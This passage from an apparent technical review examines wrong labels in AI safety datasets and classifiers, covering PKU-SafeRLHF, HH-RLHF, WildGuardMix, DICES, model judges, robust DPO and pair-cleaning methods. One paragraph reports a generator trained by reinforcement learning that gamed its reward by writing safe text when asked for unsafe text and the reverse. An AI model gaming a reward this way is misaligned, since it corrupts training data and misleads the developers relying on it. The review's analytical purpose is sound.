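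A language model first labels every ad as clickbait or benign, following a written description. The system then clusters similar ads within each group. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the model's labels are probably unreliable, so the system searches there for pairs of very similar ads with opposite labels. Experts judge these pairs. If there are too many, the system prioritises pairs that cover more of the collection, which adds the diversity that Markov and colleagues' loop lacked. The researchers split the expert labels at random, using one part to fine-tune the model and the other to measure its agreement with the experts. They repeat the process until agreement stops rising.

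Krause and Chang compared this with fine-tuning on about 100,000 labels from crowdworkers, of which around 95% were "benign". They tested two small models on an easier and a harder task, and measured agreement with experts by Cohen's kappa. On the easier task, the model with 3.25 billion parameters scored 0.36 with the crowdworkers' labels and 0.56 with about 400 expert labels. On the harder task, it scored 0.23 with the crowdworkers' labels and 0.38 with about 250 expert labels. The model with 1.8 billion parameters did about as well with a few hundred expert labels as with the 100,000 from crowdworkers, going from 0.24 to 0.25 on the easier task and staying at 0.13 on the harder one.

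The larger model still fell well short of the experts, who agreed with each other at 0.81 and 0.78. The reduction in these experiments was 250- to 400-fold. The "10,000x" in the title refers to larger models in production, for which the post gives no detailed results.

It's also unclear how much of the gain came from choosing the examples well. The comparison replaced crowdworkers with experts at the same time, and the crowdworkers' labels had agreed with the experts' at a kappa of only 0.59 on one task and 0.41 on the other. The share of positive examples rose too, from about 5% to about 40%. A third condition, with experts labelling a few hundred randomly chosen ads, would have helped separate the effect of selection. Krause and Chang say that the method reliably beats crowdsourced data only when the labels reach a kappa above 0.8, which their experts narrowly missed on the harder task.

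The test also favoured the new method. The researchers evaluated every model on the hard pairs that the selection process had found, which are much more like the curated training data than like the crowdworkers' ads. Good results on these pairs don't establish how a model performs on ordinary ads. The published design also doesn't include a random sample, so if the first model labels a whole cluster of clickbait as benign, and nothing nearby as clickbait, there is no overlap and the experts never see the cluster.

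### Writing the missing examples

When traffic contains too few examples even for active learning, developers can have a language model write some. Markov and colleagues did this before they had a classifier, because they could find few public examples of self-harm or graphic violence. Their template for self-harm posts varied details such as the narrator, the time and the kind of text, and required a randomly chosen word. It also banned the phrase "self-harm", presumably so that the classifier couldn't rely on it. Later, when some categories still had too few examples after several rounds of active learning, they showed the model real examples, asked for more and sent the results to be labelled. They report a clear improvement.

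They also wrote templates by hand, such as "[subject] is selfish", which is hateful when the subject is a group of people and harmless when it is an object like a black blanket. The researchers think such contrasts helped because neither the insult nor the group's name alone determines the label. The next table shows AUPRC on real traffic for four of their eight categories. They trained the classifier first on about 90,000 public examples, then added 69,000 synthetic ones, and finally added 60,000 labelled items of real traffic.

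| Category | Public examples | With synthetic examples | With real traffic as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Hateful threats | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

The synthetic examples raised the score in seven of the eight categories, though only slightly for self-harm, and lowered it for graphic violence. Adding real traffic then raised the score by more than the synthetic examples had in every category except sexual content involving minors. Synthetic data looks most useful for getting started or for fixing a specific fault someone has already diagnosed.

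Markov and colleagues also generated a set twice the size of their labelled data. If they had asked for harmful text, they labelled the result "harmful" without checking it. Adding this set made the classifier worse. Earlier studies had found that such data helped, but mostly where only a handful of real labels existed. The researchers suspect that the errors in the generated set did more damage because they already had plenty of good data.

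Chu and colleagues asked an uncensored model to write three harmful variants of each of 882 harmless prompts, for 2,646 in all. People who checked the variants judged only 633 harmful enough to keep. A developer who had labelled every variant harmful because the model was asked for harmful ones would have mislabelled up to about three quarters of them.

Training on harder generated examples can also make a classifier worse in some respects. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple, 2025) describes a safety classifier with only 300 million parameters. The researchers collected training examples that the classifier found difficult, leaving out the most difficult fifth as probable errors. They fine-tuned a larger model on these examples, had it write 10,000 new ones and trained the classifier on the result.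 On ToxicChat, a test set of real conversations, the classifier ranked prompts better, with AUPRC rising from 0.737 to 0.783, but made worse decisions at the threshold in use, with F1 falling from 0.69 to 0.57.

Ilin and colleagues next trained the generator by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each example that the classifier got wrong. AUPRC was 0.776 after one round and fell to 0.694 after two, below its value before they added any generated data. The generator had learned to earn its reward by writing safe text when asked for unsafe text, and unsafe text when asked for safe. This made the labels wrong, so the classifier's correct answers were often counted as errors. The researchers discovered this only when they read the generated examples.

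## How often are safety labels wrong, and why?

Ilin and colleagues could read the examples and see that their generated labels were backwards. Wrong labels in ordinary datasets are harder to count, because someone has to supply a better judgement to compare each label with. Published estimates of the error rate range from a few per cent to more than a quarter, depending largely on who checked the labels and which examples they checked.

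Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) made an early estimate in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* that an average of 6.16% of labels were wrong across 11 datasets, with rates ranging from about 2% to 15%. Their algorithm turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and flags a label that differs from those of nearby texts. This assumes that similar texts deserve the same label, which is not true of contrast pairs (harmful and harmless examples that resemble each other on the surface).

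The researchers also had people recheck the labels on 2,000 online comments from one of the datasets. These reviewers rejected 415 of the 1,000 labels that the algorithm had flagged and 189 of the 1,000 that it hadn't. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the algorithm finds 69% of errors (415 out of 604). But half of this sample was flagged, compared with 4.82% of the full collection. Weighted by the real sizes of the two groups, these results imply that the reviewers would have rejected about 20% of all the labels, and that the algorithm would have flagged only a tenth of those.

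The 20% figure isn't necessarily the true error rate. Zhu and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if 30% of its original raters called it toxic, and the people who rechecked the comments may have used a different standard. A label can be rejected because the labeller made a mistake, the policy was unclear, people sincerely disagreed, or the labeller was answering a different question from the one that matters for training.

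### Slips and unclear rules

A slip is a label that the labeller would change on a second look. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, a user asks how to hack Amazon to get free books, the assistant replies that there is no legal way to do it, and the label is "unsafe". A careless labeller makes many slips. In a Google project described in *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 people each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations. The researchers discarded the ratings from 19 people, for reasons such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

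Quality control still lets some wrong labels through. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), which introduced the preference dataset of that name, describes a process in which GPT-4 assists the labellers and inspects each batch. People then check 10% of the data and require a quality of at least 85%. A batch can therefore pass even if 15% of the sampled labels are wrong.

When the policy is unclear, even careful labellers produce inconsistent data. As in the red-team study by Ganguli and colleagues, Anthropic gave the crowdworkers who built its HH-RLHF dataset no definition of harm, because it wanted more varied conversations. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) audited the dataset and found that some workers, asked to provoke harmful answers, wrote about violent crimes, while others asked what the assistant would spell in alphabet soup or whether time flows only forward.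 Without a definition of harm, nobody can say which of these workers made a mistake.

Two clear policies can also conflict. *CourtGuard* (2026) presents a system for judging text under whichever written policy a developer supplies. When the researchers applied a rubric based on the hazard categories of MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks, to PKU-SafeRLHF, some labels flipped. These were mostly for borderline answers that neutrally stated facts relevant to a harm. The original labellers had accepted such answers if they seemed to carry no risk, but under the new rubric they were unsafe if they could help someone cause harm. A developer who merges datasets made under two such policies gets contradictory labels even if no labeller has made a mistake.

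### Right answers to the wrong question

The largest problem in preference data is usually different. As the first section described, Kumar and colleagues used a language model to check two preference datasets for safety in their work on curriculum learning. The model classified 82.2% of the chosen answers in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected answers in HH-RLHF as safe. Kumar and colleagues describe the safety labels in PKU-SafeRLHF as "effectively inverted". They kept only the 10,931 of 92,840 pairs (11.8%) that had a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one.

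Their own figures show that very few pairs are literally inverted, with an unsafe answer chosen over a safe one. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 17.8% of the chosen answers were safe, and 16.0% of all pairs had a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one, so both answers were safe in the remaining 1.8%. Since 2.1% of the rejected answers were safe, only about 0.3% of pairs were inverted. The same calculation for HH-RLHF shows that 1.8% of its pairs were inverted.

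| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Safe | Safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

In nearly all the discarded pairs, both answers are unsafe or both are safe. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the labellers mostly had to choose between two harmful answers, and they may well have correctly picked the less harmful one. But preference training on such pairs can make a harmful answer more likely while making a worse one less likely.

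*Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (2025) supports this reading. The researchers used a different model, MD-Judge, to score both answers in every PKU-SafeRLHF pair. They looked closely at one category of harm and concluded that its preference labels were not of particularly low quality.

The dataset also contains the information a developer needs to avoid the problem. *PKU-SafeRLHF* gives each answer its own safety label before comparing it with another answer. The label is "safe" only if the answer poses no risk in any of 19 categories. Developers who use only the comparisons discard these labels.

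The HH-RLHF figures have a different explanation. In about 73% of that dataset, workers picked the more *helpful* of two answers, often on subjects like cooking. In most of these pairs both answers are safe, and the label has nothing to do with safety. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a user asked for Senator Elizabeth Warren's home address, and the worker preferred "Sure, what's your question?" to a refusal. Neither answer contains the address, but training on the pair still rewards a model for sounding willing.

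Truly inverted pairs make up 1.8% of HH-RLHF, but they matter more than their small share of the dataset implies, because only about 10% of its pairs contain one safe and one unsafe answer. The unsafe answer was preferred in nearly a fifth of those, compared with about 2% in PKU-SafeRLHF.

The part of HH-RLHF that does concern harm has the same weakness as PKU-SafeRLHF. Its workers had to pick out the more harmful of two answers, and the other one became "chosen". Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the 42,000 chosen conversations in this part and sorted them into three groups:

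- **Acceptable (11.8%).** The assistant declined for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful.
- **Unhelpful (44.5%).** The answer was harmless only because the model had failed, for instance by repeating the question or printing a row of symbols.
- **Harmful (43.7%).** The assistant did what the attacker wanted, or insulted a minority group, but the alternative was worse.

Sampling could explain much of the gap between the 43.7% and the 6.6% of chosen answers that Kumar and colleagues' judge found unsafe in HH-RLHF. They sampled single-turn conversations from both parts of the dataset. If about 27% of those came from the harm part, and 43.7% of the chosen answers in that share were harmful, the expected figure would be around 12%. The remaining gap is small enough that a difference in standards could explain it.

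Zhu and colleagues turned these comparisons into absolute labels by splitting each pair in the harm part of HH-RLHF and labelling the chosen conversation "harmless" and the other "harmful". Two small language models fine-tuned on the result scored 49.7% and 50.3% on held-out examples labelled the same way, no better than chance. The algorithm's estimate that 15.11% of this dataset's labels are wrong, the highest of the 11 datasets, is therefore partly a product of the split, and the original comparisons could all have been correct.

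### What relabelling changed in WildGuardMix

In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had people relabel part of WildGuardMix, the dataset used to train the WildGuard classifier. To select difficult prompts, they trained three small classifiers on a tenth of the data, used them to score the rest, and chose prompts whose average predicted probability of harm was between 0.35 and 0.65. About 70% of these were adversarial, meaning the writer had disguised the request, often as fiction or role-play.

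Six university students relabelled 1,275 prompts without seeing the original labels, typically spending about a minute on each. For each prompt, they wrote down what the user seemed to want and then chose one of four labels, from "completely safe" to "completely harmful". After the researchers reduced the four labels to two, 15.2% of prompts had changed from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe.

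Both figures must be shares of all relabelled prompts, because they add up to 27.5%, the share of all relabelled prompts whose labels changed. The paper's wording, however, suggests that 15.2% is the share of originally *safe* prompts that changed. The breakdown by prompt type also uses shares of all prompts of each type. Labels changed from safe to harmful for 18.7% of adversarial prompts and 7.0% of the others, and weighting these figures by the 70.1% of prompts that were adversarial gives 15.2% again. The proportion of "safe" labels that changed must therefore be higher than 15.2%. It would be about 30% if half of the prompts were originally labelled safe.

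These results don't give an error rate for WildGuardMix as a whole, because the selection left out the easy prompts. They don't quite give one for the hard prompts either, because the students often disagreed with each other. Their Cohen's kappa was only 0.55. If they used "safe" and "harmful" about equally often, any two of them would have differed on about 22% of prompts, not much less than the 27.5% on which they differed from the original labels. One student labelled a request for an insult about someone's hairy back "completely harmful", but another careful reader could easily call it harmless.

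There is some evidence that the new labels are better anyway. Ferrao and colleagues trained the same classifier twice on the same prompts, changing only the labels. Its average F1 on separate test data was 0.800 with the original labels and 0.811 with the students'. The gain is small given that more than a quarter of the labels changed, roughly as one would expect if many of the changes replaced one defensible judgement with another.

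The higher rate for adversarial prompts suggests that disguises hid harmful requests from the automated labelling more often than from the students. A classifier trained on the original labels would have learned to accept some of the disguises it is supposed to catch.

### When careful people disagree

Studying sincere disagreement requires many judgements of the same item, but most datasets have only three to five. The smaller of the two DICES datasets has 104 per conversation, excluding those from careless raters. All the raters lived in the United States, and the researchers recruited them to balance age groups and ethnic backgrounds. Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy, and a "yes" to any question counted as a rating of unsafe.

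Google's trust and safety experts also labelled the conversations. One expert labelled each conversation, and a pool of five checked the label. The experts disagreed with the majority of the crowd on 34% of the conversations. Only the experts found the conversation unsafe in 30% of all cases, and only the crowd did in 4%. The experts write the guidelines, so they may have spotted violations that ordinary people missed. They may also have applied a stricter standard than most people hold. We can't tell which from the labels alone, so a developer who counts the 34% as crowd errors is assuming that the experts' standard is right.

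Some of the disagreement within the crowd is associated with people's backgrounds. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) measured how well members of a group among the 104 DICES raters agreed with each other and how well they agreed with everyone else, correcting both for chance. The first divided by the second is 1 if group membership makes no difference.

| Group | People | Agreement within the group | Agreement with everyone else | Ratio |
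|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

The white men agreed with each other mainly because they chose "safe" almost three times as often as "unsafe", compared with less than twice as often among all raters. The Asian women agreed with each other less than with raters outside the group, so treating them as a group with a shared view would be a mistake.

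The groups are tiny, however, and the researchers ran so many tests that some results would have looked significant by chance. After a correction for the number of tests, only the White men's ratio remained significant. Neither age nor gender alone had a significant effect. All the agreement scores are low, so people disagreed a lot even with others of the same background.

The evidence is stronger across countries. Prabhakaran and colleagues ran the same analysis on how more than 4,000 people in eight regions judged offensive social media posts. People in North America, Western Europe and Sub-Saharan Africa agreed with others in their own region 22% to 36% more than with outsiders, and these results held after the correction. Recruiting labellers in a single country will therefore leave out some systematic differences of opinion, and the resulting errors can affect some groups of users more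 than others.

### One label or the whole spread?

Most developers reduce the judgements on an item to one label, usually by majority vote. A deployed classifier has to allow or block each request, so someone eventually has to decide which requests to block. Voting also cancels out isolated mistakes with little effort. And if a company has written a policy, labelling is meant to apply that policy rather than survey opinion about it.

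Aroyo et al. and Prabhakaran et al. argue for keeping each rater's judgement. A majority vote gives the same label to a conversation that 55% of raters find unsafe and one that all of them find unsafe. The majority can also outvote a minority who all see the same problem, perhaps because an insult is aimed at them.

Small panels also make the vote unreliable. If 40% of the population would call a conversation unsafe, three randomly chosen raters would return a majority for "unsafe" about 35% of the time, and five raters about 32% of the time. The label then depends on which raters were chosen, even if every rater is careful and sincere.

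But both groups of researchers admit a problem with keeping the spread: nobody can reliably tell sincere disagreement from carelessness. Giving every conversation the same label was one of the signs that led to a rater's removal from DICES. A rater who sincerely judged all 350 conversations safe would have looked just like one who wasn't reading them.

A developer can combine the two approaches by storing every judgement and still training on one label. The stored judgements make it possible to change the rule for choosing that label later, or to give disputed cases a label of their own. The rule needn't be a majority vote. Zhu and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if at least 30% of raters said it was, but as a threat if at least 10% did. A low threshold makes sense where missing a harmful case is worse than a false alarm. None of these choices can be revisited if only the majority label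 is kept, so it seems wise to keep the individual judgements even for a classifier that will never use them.

### Model judges as labellers

Several of the figures above rest on the verdicts of language models, which also make mistakes. Kumar and colleagues tested their judge, GPT-4o-mini, on 200 answers, half of which it had labelled safe and half unsafe. Two of the researchers labelled the answers without seeing its verdicts, then resolved their disagreements. The judge's verdicts matched their labels on 93% of the answers. On the same answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 matched 91% of the labels, Llama Guard 2 matched 84.5% and Claude Sonnet 5 matched 82%. Sonnet is the more capable of the two Claude models, so a more capable judge doesn't necessarily apply the standard a developer has in mind.

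In 13 of the 14 disagreements, the judge mistakenly labelled a harmful answer safe. Its "unsafe" verdicts were right 99% of the time and its "safe" verdicts 87% of the time.

This affects the two preference datasets differently. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the judge called both answers unsafe in 82% of pairs. If 1% of those verdicts on rejected answers were wrong, the share of inverted pairs would rise only from 0.3% to about 1%, so the conclusion holds. In HH-RLHF, the judge called both answers safe in 85% of pairs. Some of those chosen answers were probably harmful, so the true share of inverted pairs is likely higher than 1.8%. How much higher is unclear, because the test used answers to blatantly harmful prompts, while most of HH-RLHF is about harmless subjects.

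Model judges and people both do worse on subtler questions. Ferrao and colleagues used a Gemma model to decide whether a generated description of a user's intent matched the one a student had written. On 100 examples, the model agreed with an expert 74% of the time. A second person agreed with the same expert 80% of the time.

Even a good judge can't measure label noise directly. Suppose that a share $e$ of a dataset's labels is wrong, and that the judge is wrong on a share $j$ of items, independently of the labels. The judge and the label disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so the share of disagreements is

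$$d = e(1-j) + (1-e)j$$

With $j = 7\%$, a perfectly labelled dataset would appear to have 7% wrong labels, and one with 10% wrong labels would appear to have 15.6%. A developer who knows $j$ can calculate the true rate $e$ from the apparent rate $d$ using $e = (d-j)/(1-2j)$.

The formula requires the judge to be equally reliable on harmful and harmless items, which GPT-4o-mini was not. It also requires the judge's mistakes to be unrelated to the labellers', which is doubtful when similar models do both jobs. GPT-4 helped to label PKU-SafeRLHF, and GPT-4o-mini, from the same company, later checked it. If both models make the same mistake on an item, the check misses it. A developer can find these errors only by having people read some of the items on which the judge and the label agree.

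## How can wrong labels be found, repaired or tolerated?

The harm from wrong labels depends on how they are distributed. Errors scattered at random mostly make a model less decisive, while errors concentrated in one kind of request can teach it the wrong behaviour for those requests.

### What flipped labels do to training

Suppose one answer in every preference pair is really better, and a random share $e$ of the labels is wrong. DPO, the preference-training method from the first section, gives each pair the loss $\ell(m) = -\log \sigma(m)$. The margin $m$ is $\beta$ times how much training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

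If the model favours the better answer by the same margin $m$ on every pair, the correctly labelled pairs have loss $\ell(m)$ and the flipped ones have loss $\ell(-m)$. The average loss and its slope are

$$L(m) = (1-e)\,\ell(m) + e\,\ell(-m), \qquad L'(m) = \sigma(m) - (1-e)$$

The slope is zero when $\sigma(m) = 1-e$, so the loss is lowest at

$$m^* = \log\frac{1-e}{e}$$

If every label is correct, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, but if 20% are wrong, the loss is lowest at a margin of log 4, about 1.39. At that margin, each flipped pair pulls on the model four times as hard as each correct pair, but correct pairs are four times as common, so the pulls cancel out. The model still learns the right preference. With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 1.39 means training has multiplied the odds of the better answer over the worse one by about a million.

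This calculation assumes that the model treats all pairs alike, but a large model can tell them apart by their wording and learn a positive margin for the correct pairs and a negative one for the flipped pairs. A single margin of 1.39 leaves an average loss of 0.50, while memorising every label would bring the loss close to zero, so training pushes the model towards memorising. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) also show, in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, that a reward model's expected loss on noisy data is a weighted sum of the loss on true labels and the loss on wrong ones, so minimising it means fitting both.

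Stopping training early may not prevent models from memorising wrong labels. *ChronoSelect* (2025) summarises research in which neural networks learned simple patterns from clean data first and fitted wrong labels later. Many cleaning methods therefore treat an example with a persistently low loss as correctly labelled. But *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found the opposite on arithmetic tasks, where models memorised the wrong labels faster than the clean ones, and more capacity sped this up. Each update in those experiments used the whole dataset, which is not how developers usually fine-tune language models. Still, the result is a reason to check for memorised errors even after a short training run.

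Systematic errors are worse than random ones. Suppose labellers get 5% of ordinary comparisons wrong, but 60% of those where the user disguised the request as fiction. For the disguised requests, the best margin is log(0.4/0.6), or −0.41, so the model learns to prefer the worse answer. If these requests make up 5% of the data, the overall error rate is still only about 8%. In the student relabelling of WildGuardMix, labels changed more often for adversarial prompts than for others, which suggests that this is a realistic worry.

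### Losses that allow for wrong labels

One way to tolerate wrong labels is to change the loss. *PORT* (2026) sorts the DPO variants designed for noisy data into those that smooth the labels, those that filter the pairs and those that reweight the pairs.

Conservative DPO smooths the labels by treating each one as if it had a chance $e$ of being wrong. It uses the loss $(1-e)\,\ell(m) + e\,\ell(-m)$ on every pair. Pushing the margin $m$ of any single pair beyond $\log\frac{1-e}{e}$ no longer lowers the loss, which limits how strongly the model can memorise an error. But if a share $e$ of the labels really is wrong, the smoothing adds to the noise already in them. At 20%, this lowers the best common margin from 1.39 to 0.75.

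Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the second term instead of adding it:

$$\ell_{\text{robust}}(m) = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell(m) - e\,\ell(-m)}{1-2e}$$

Here $m$ is the margin in the direction of the label. With probability $1-e$ the label is right and the loss is as written. With probability $e$ the label is wrong, which swaps $m$ and $-m$. Averaging over the two cases cancels the $\ell(-m)$ terms and gives $\ell(m)$ the coefficient $\frac{(1-e)^2 - e^2}{1-2e} = 1$, so the average loss equals the loss that clean labels would have given.

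Chowdhury and colleagues show that robust DPO, which corrects for wrong labels, needs roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as much data as plain DPO needs with clean labels, where $e$ is the fraction of preference labels that are flipped.

| Share of labels flipped | Best margin for plain DPO | Data needed by robust DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.94 | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 2.20 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 1.39 | 2.8 times |
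| 40% | 0.41 | 25 times |

Robust DPO also gives every pair, including the flipped ones, a larger gradient weight than plain DPO does. The difference is $e/(1-2e)$, which stays constant however well the model already fits the label. The correction works on average, but it does not stop a model from memorising individual errors.

Developers also have to supply $e$, which the theory assumes they know. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning it by cross-validation, trying several values and testing each on held-out data. Published estimates vary too widely to be much help. For HH-RLHF, Zhu and colleagues put the error rate at 15%, while Pan and colleagues put it at 39%. Robust DPO would need about twice as much data at the first rate and about 20 times as much at the second.

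In the original experiments on robust DPO, Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small model, GPT-2 Large, to write positive film reviews, and deliberately flipped 40% of the preference labels. With flipped labels, plain DPO scored 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and robust DPO 0.99, which matched plain DPO's score with clean labels. However, the flipped labels were the kind of noise that robust DPO assumes, at a known rate.

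Later comparisons by other researchers are less favourable to robust DPO, which on present evidence is a poor substitute for better labels. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a language model judges how helpful the answers are. With Llama 3 8B, robust DPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 37.3%, compared with 40.8% for plain DPO. Yeh and Li trained the same base model on four uncleaned preference datasets, and robust DPO earned a lower average reward than plain DPO on all of them.

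### Preventing and auditing errors

Markov and colleagues put much of their effort into preventing labelling errors when they built OpenAI's moderation classifier. They defined categories that overlapped as little as possible and divided them by severity, which they say reduces disagreement. They held regular calibration sessions to discuss ambiguous cases and items on which outside labellers and OpenAI's auditors disagreed. After each session, they added examples and clearer rules to the instructions.

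The researchers audited each category separately. A random sample would contain almost nothing harmful, so the auditors checked 10 random items that the labellers had marked as harmful, to find false alarms, and 10 that the current classifier scored above 50%, to find harmful items the labellers had missed. The researchers then calculated the labellers' F1, treating the auditors' verdicts as correct.

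Suppose the auditors confirm eight of the ten self-harm labels. They also find that nine of the ten high-scoring items are harmful, and that the labellers caught six of those nine. If the labellers didn't flag the one harmless item, they have 14 hits, two false alarms and three misses across both groups, for an F1 of 0.85. A low score in one category shows where the labellers need retraining.

Twenty items are enough to notice a serious problem but not to measure it precisely. If eight of ten labels are right, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of correct labels runs from about 44% to 97%. The audit also can't find harmful items that both the labellers and the classifier missed, so it also needs a random check of low-scoring items.

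### Models that check the labels

Markov and colleagues looked for labelling errors by periodically splitting the training set in two and training a separate model on each half. Each model scored the half it hadn't seen, and the researchers flagged every item whose score contradicted its label. The split matters because a model trained on a wrong label may have memorised it.

A flagged item may be correctly labelled, since the model can be wrong. Auditors therefore checked a random sample of the flagged items. If more than 30% of the sample was mislabelled, labellers relabelled all the flagged items. At that threshold, people relabel at most about three items for each error they find. If 5% of all labels were wrong, relabelling at random would take 20 items per error.

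The check works best on scattered errors. If labellers always mark a certain kind of threat as harmless, both halves contain the mistake, both models learn it and the check flags nothing.

Alibaba's Qwen team used a similar split for its safety classifier, but gave some of the disagreements their own label. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a training set of over 1.19 million examples, which the team divided into parts A and B.

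1. **Train two models on part A.** One trains on a sample with extra safe examples and the other on a sample with extra unsafe ones. This makes one of them strict and the other permissive.
2. **Label part B.** Both models judge every example. Where they agree, their verdict becomes the label. Where they conflict, the label becomes "controversial".
3. **Swap the parts.** Two models trained on part B label part A in the same way.
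4. **Refine the labels.** The team splits the data again and uses models trained on one half to improve the labels of the other, with a larger model, Qwen3-32B, as the teacher.

The report contradicts itself about which sample produces the strict model. It first says that doubling the share of safe examples made a classifier more permissive, as expected if the model learns that most requests are fine. It then says that the strict model was trained with extra safe examples. The mix-up doesn't affect the "controversial" labels, because a conflict counts the same way whichever model is stricter. But anyone who copies the method should test which ratio makes the model stricter.

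The third label lets a developer decide later how to treat borderline cases. The finished classifier counts them as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. On prompts from ToxicChat, the largest version, with 8 billion parameters, had an F1 of 82.8 in loose mode and 68.9 in strict mode. On Aegis, another test set, it had an F1 of 76.0 in loose mode and 91.4 in strict mode. Differences this large suggest that many of the conflicts come from differing policies, and that forcing a single label on them would have made some labels wrong for some users.

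The headline average F1 of 90.0 on English prompts overstates the performance a developer would get. It uses whichever mode did better on each test set, but a deployed classifier has to run in one mode. With either mode fixed, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of an older classifier, PolyGuard.

Qwen models had also supplied many of the original labels, so the strict model, the permissive model and the teacher may repeat those models' errors instead of catching them.

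### Remove a suspect pair or flip it?

Once a check has flagged a preference pair, the developer can remove it or swap the two answers. Swapping keeps more data, but removal usually gave better results when Yeh and Li compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets: HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset, then scored the trained models' answers with a separate reward model.

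The methods differ mainly in how they identify suspect pairs. One uses GPT-4o to score both answers and flags the pair if the rejected answer scores higher. Another uses eight reward models trained on the dataset itself to find pairs in which the chosen answer scores only slightly higher than the rejected one, or lower. A third uses six publicly available reward models and flags a pair if all of them, or more than half, score the rejected answer higher. Others rely on cruder signs of quality, such as how many topics a prompt covers.

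The table shows average rewards on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the uncleaned data gave 6.318.

| How the method finds suspect pairs | Removed | Flipped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as a single judge | 6.928 | 5.745 |
| Small reward gap | 6.482 | 6.125 |
| All six reward models agree | 3.273 | 3.201 |
| Most of the six reward models agree | 8.478 | 3.179 |

Five of the detection methods came in both versions, which gives 20 comparisons across the four datasets. Removal had the higher reward in 16 of them, and removal by majority vote had the highest average reward on every dataset.

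Flipping flagged labels helps only if more than half of them are inverted. If 30 of 100 flagged pairs are inverted and the rest are correct, flipping them all turns 30 wrong labels into 70. Flipping also can't repair pairs in which both answers are harmful, which make up about 82% of PKU-SafeRLHF by Kumar and colleagues' count. Yeh and Li read 50 flagged pairs from HelpSteer2 and found that many had a poor prompt, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any product data. A model learns little from such pairs, whichever answer is labelled as better.

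Their explanation for the success of majority voting is less convincing. They suggest that when both answers are harmful, a single judge keeps the pair about half the time, while a committee's votes are mixed, which makes it more likely to remove the pair. But their rule keeps the pair when the vote splits three to three. If six models voted at random, more than half would vote against the label only 34% of the time, so the committee would remove fewer of these pairs than the single judge. A simpler explanation is that several models voting together make fewer mistakes than one model alone.

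The PKU-SafeRLHF reward after unanimous-vote removal is also puzzling. Every pair flagged by a unanimous vote is also flagged by a majority vote, so unanimous removal deletes fewer pairs. Its reward would be expected to fall between 6.318, the score for uncleaned data, and 8.478, the score for majority-vote removal, but it was 3.273. GPT-4o's direct comparisons of the models' answers showed no similar drop. It rated the answers after majority-vote flipping at least as good as those from uncleaned data in 55% of cases, even though their average reward was half as high, at 3.179. That 55% includes ties, so it isn't evidence of improvement either. The broader pattern across datasets is better evidence against flipping than the drop to 3.179.

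Majority-vote removal improved results on PKU-SafeRLHF with all five base models that Yeh and Li tried, and with seven of eight training algorithms. It raised the reward for robust DPO from 4.900 to 6.036, but plain DPO scored higher than that even on the uncleaned data. The same cleaning failed in some other settings. For example, it lowered the reward on HelpSteer2 from 6.920 to 4.305 with an algorithm called CPO.

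Yeh and Li acknowledge that nobody knows which labels in these datasets are truly wrong, so they can't say how many errors each method caught or how many good pairs it discarded. Their scores also somewhat favour cleaning by reward models, because a reward model assigns them. Neither of their measures counts harmful answers, so a developer training for safety would still have to test for those.

### What heavy cleaning deletes

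The main objection to automatic removal is that it deletes rare cases with correct labels. A checking model has seen few examples of an unusual harm, so it is more likely to flag their correct labels as wrong. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 correctly labelled pairs, 100 of them about a rare harm. If the checker wrongly flags 40% of the rare pairs and 4% of the others, the developer loses only 4.4% of the dataset but 40% of its examples of that harm.

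Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, offer some evidence that this happens. They trained two small reward models on about 102,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, and, with GPT-4o's help, identified 32 features clearly related to safety. A pair scored higher the more strongly its chosen answer showed the safe features, and the less strongly it showed the unsafe ones, compared with the rejected answer. They removed the lowest-scoring pairs, retrained the reward models and tested them on the safety part of RewardBench, a standard benchmark.

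| Share of pairs removed | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.30 | 94.86 |
| 2% | 93.06 | 95.41 |
| 4% | 94.20 | 96.46 |
| 6% | 93.33 | 95.56 |
| 8% | 93.38 | 95.95 |
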